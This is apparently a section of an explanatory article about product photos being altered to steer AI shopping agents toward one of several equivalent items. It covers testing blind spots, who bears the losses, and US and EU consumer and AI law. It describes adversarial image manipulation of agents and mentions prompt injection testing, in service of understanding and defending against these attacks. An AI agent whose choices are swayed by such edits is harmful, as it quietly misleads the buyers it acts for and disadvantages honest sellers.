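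For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI highlights safer responses to harmful requests, including requests to help an agent's user commit fraud. OpenAI warned in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 9 that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to a good score on prompt injection tests, since a model could ignore every hidden instruction and still prefer a lamp shown in warmer light.

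In Parker's 2025 post, Google's Chrome security team described automated attacks on its own browsing agent. The team prioritized attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as unauthorized payments or leaked passwords. That is sensible for a security team, but it gives low priority to attacks that only change which of two suitable lamps an agent chooses.

Tests of whether agents can shop won't reliably find these weaknesses. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reported that agents failed nearly half of the tasks in an experiment by the payments company Visa. Companies have good reason to fix those failures first. But if a test only checks that the agent bought a suitable television, it won't detect that an altered photo steered the agent from one suitable television to another.

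Developers may test their models for visual preferences without publishing the results. Even a few published figures, such as how much warm light or a furnished background shifts a new model's choices between identical products, would let buyers compare agents. They would also show sellers which edits to use, so a company might publish the size of the effect but withhold the most effective edits until it had reduced their influence on the model.

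### Who loses when a photo steers the choice?

The buyer loses if the lamp the agent chose is worse or more expensive than the one it would otherwise have bought. If the two lamps have the same price and quality, the buyer loses nothing, but a rival seller loses the sale.

In the earlier example of five equally attractive lamps, each of the four rivals would lose about 57 sales in every 1,000 purchases by agents after the edit that raised one lamp's share to about 43%. The rivals can respond by editing their own photos, but that costs money and may only restore the even split.

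The marketplace may not lose money at first. If it takes a percentage of each sale, it earns the same whichever of two equally priced lamps sells, and more if the agent picks a more expensive one. It loses money later if buyers return goods or stop trusting the site. The marketplace therefore has less reason than rival sellers to look for steering, although it holds the sales records that would reveal it. The company behind the agent also risks its reputation, but only if users find out.

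The losses can be larger outside ordinary shopping. Cherep and colleagues are most concerned about decisions that use images as evidence and have effects that build up over time, such as property investment. A job applicant who loses a place on a shortlist to someone with a better-edited portrait may never learn why.

### What the law requires

Consumer law covers false claims fairly well, whoever reads them. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Under the Commission's policy statement on deception, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that affects their choice. A false "best seller" badge meets that test even if an agent saw it first. Competitors can also sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act.

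A perturbation fits the ban on deception less easily because it makes no claim that a person could believe. Section 5 also bans unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. A regulator could argue that invisible pixel changes meet this test, since small losses to many buyers can count as substantial harm. But this would be an argument by analogy, and the rule was written long before AI agents shopped for people.

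The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a practice as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer into a purchase they would not otherwise have made, even when the facts are correct. A photo that shows a house with a pool it doesn't have would easily qualify. If a photo deceives only software, a court would have to decide whether misleading a consumer's agent counts as misleading the consumer.

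EU buyers can also return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. That helps only if they keep looking after they buy and find, for example, a cheaper lamp.

Marketplaces have legal duties that would help investigate manipulation more than prevent it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to collect the identity and contact details of professional sellers before those sellers can trade. In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act requires similar checks on high-volume sellers. Neither law requires marketplaces to test whether photos manipulate agents.

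The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing this problem, but it leaves out most shopping. Its ban on manipulative techniques applies to AI systems that distort people's behaviour, and a seller's photo is not an AI system. Its rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, will require protection against inputs designed to make a model err, including adversarial examples, which the Act names explicitly. High-risk uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, but not shopping. Developers of recruitment tools will therefore have to guard against altered portraits, but those rules won't require developers of shopping agents to guard against altered product photos.
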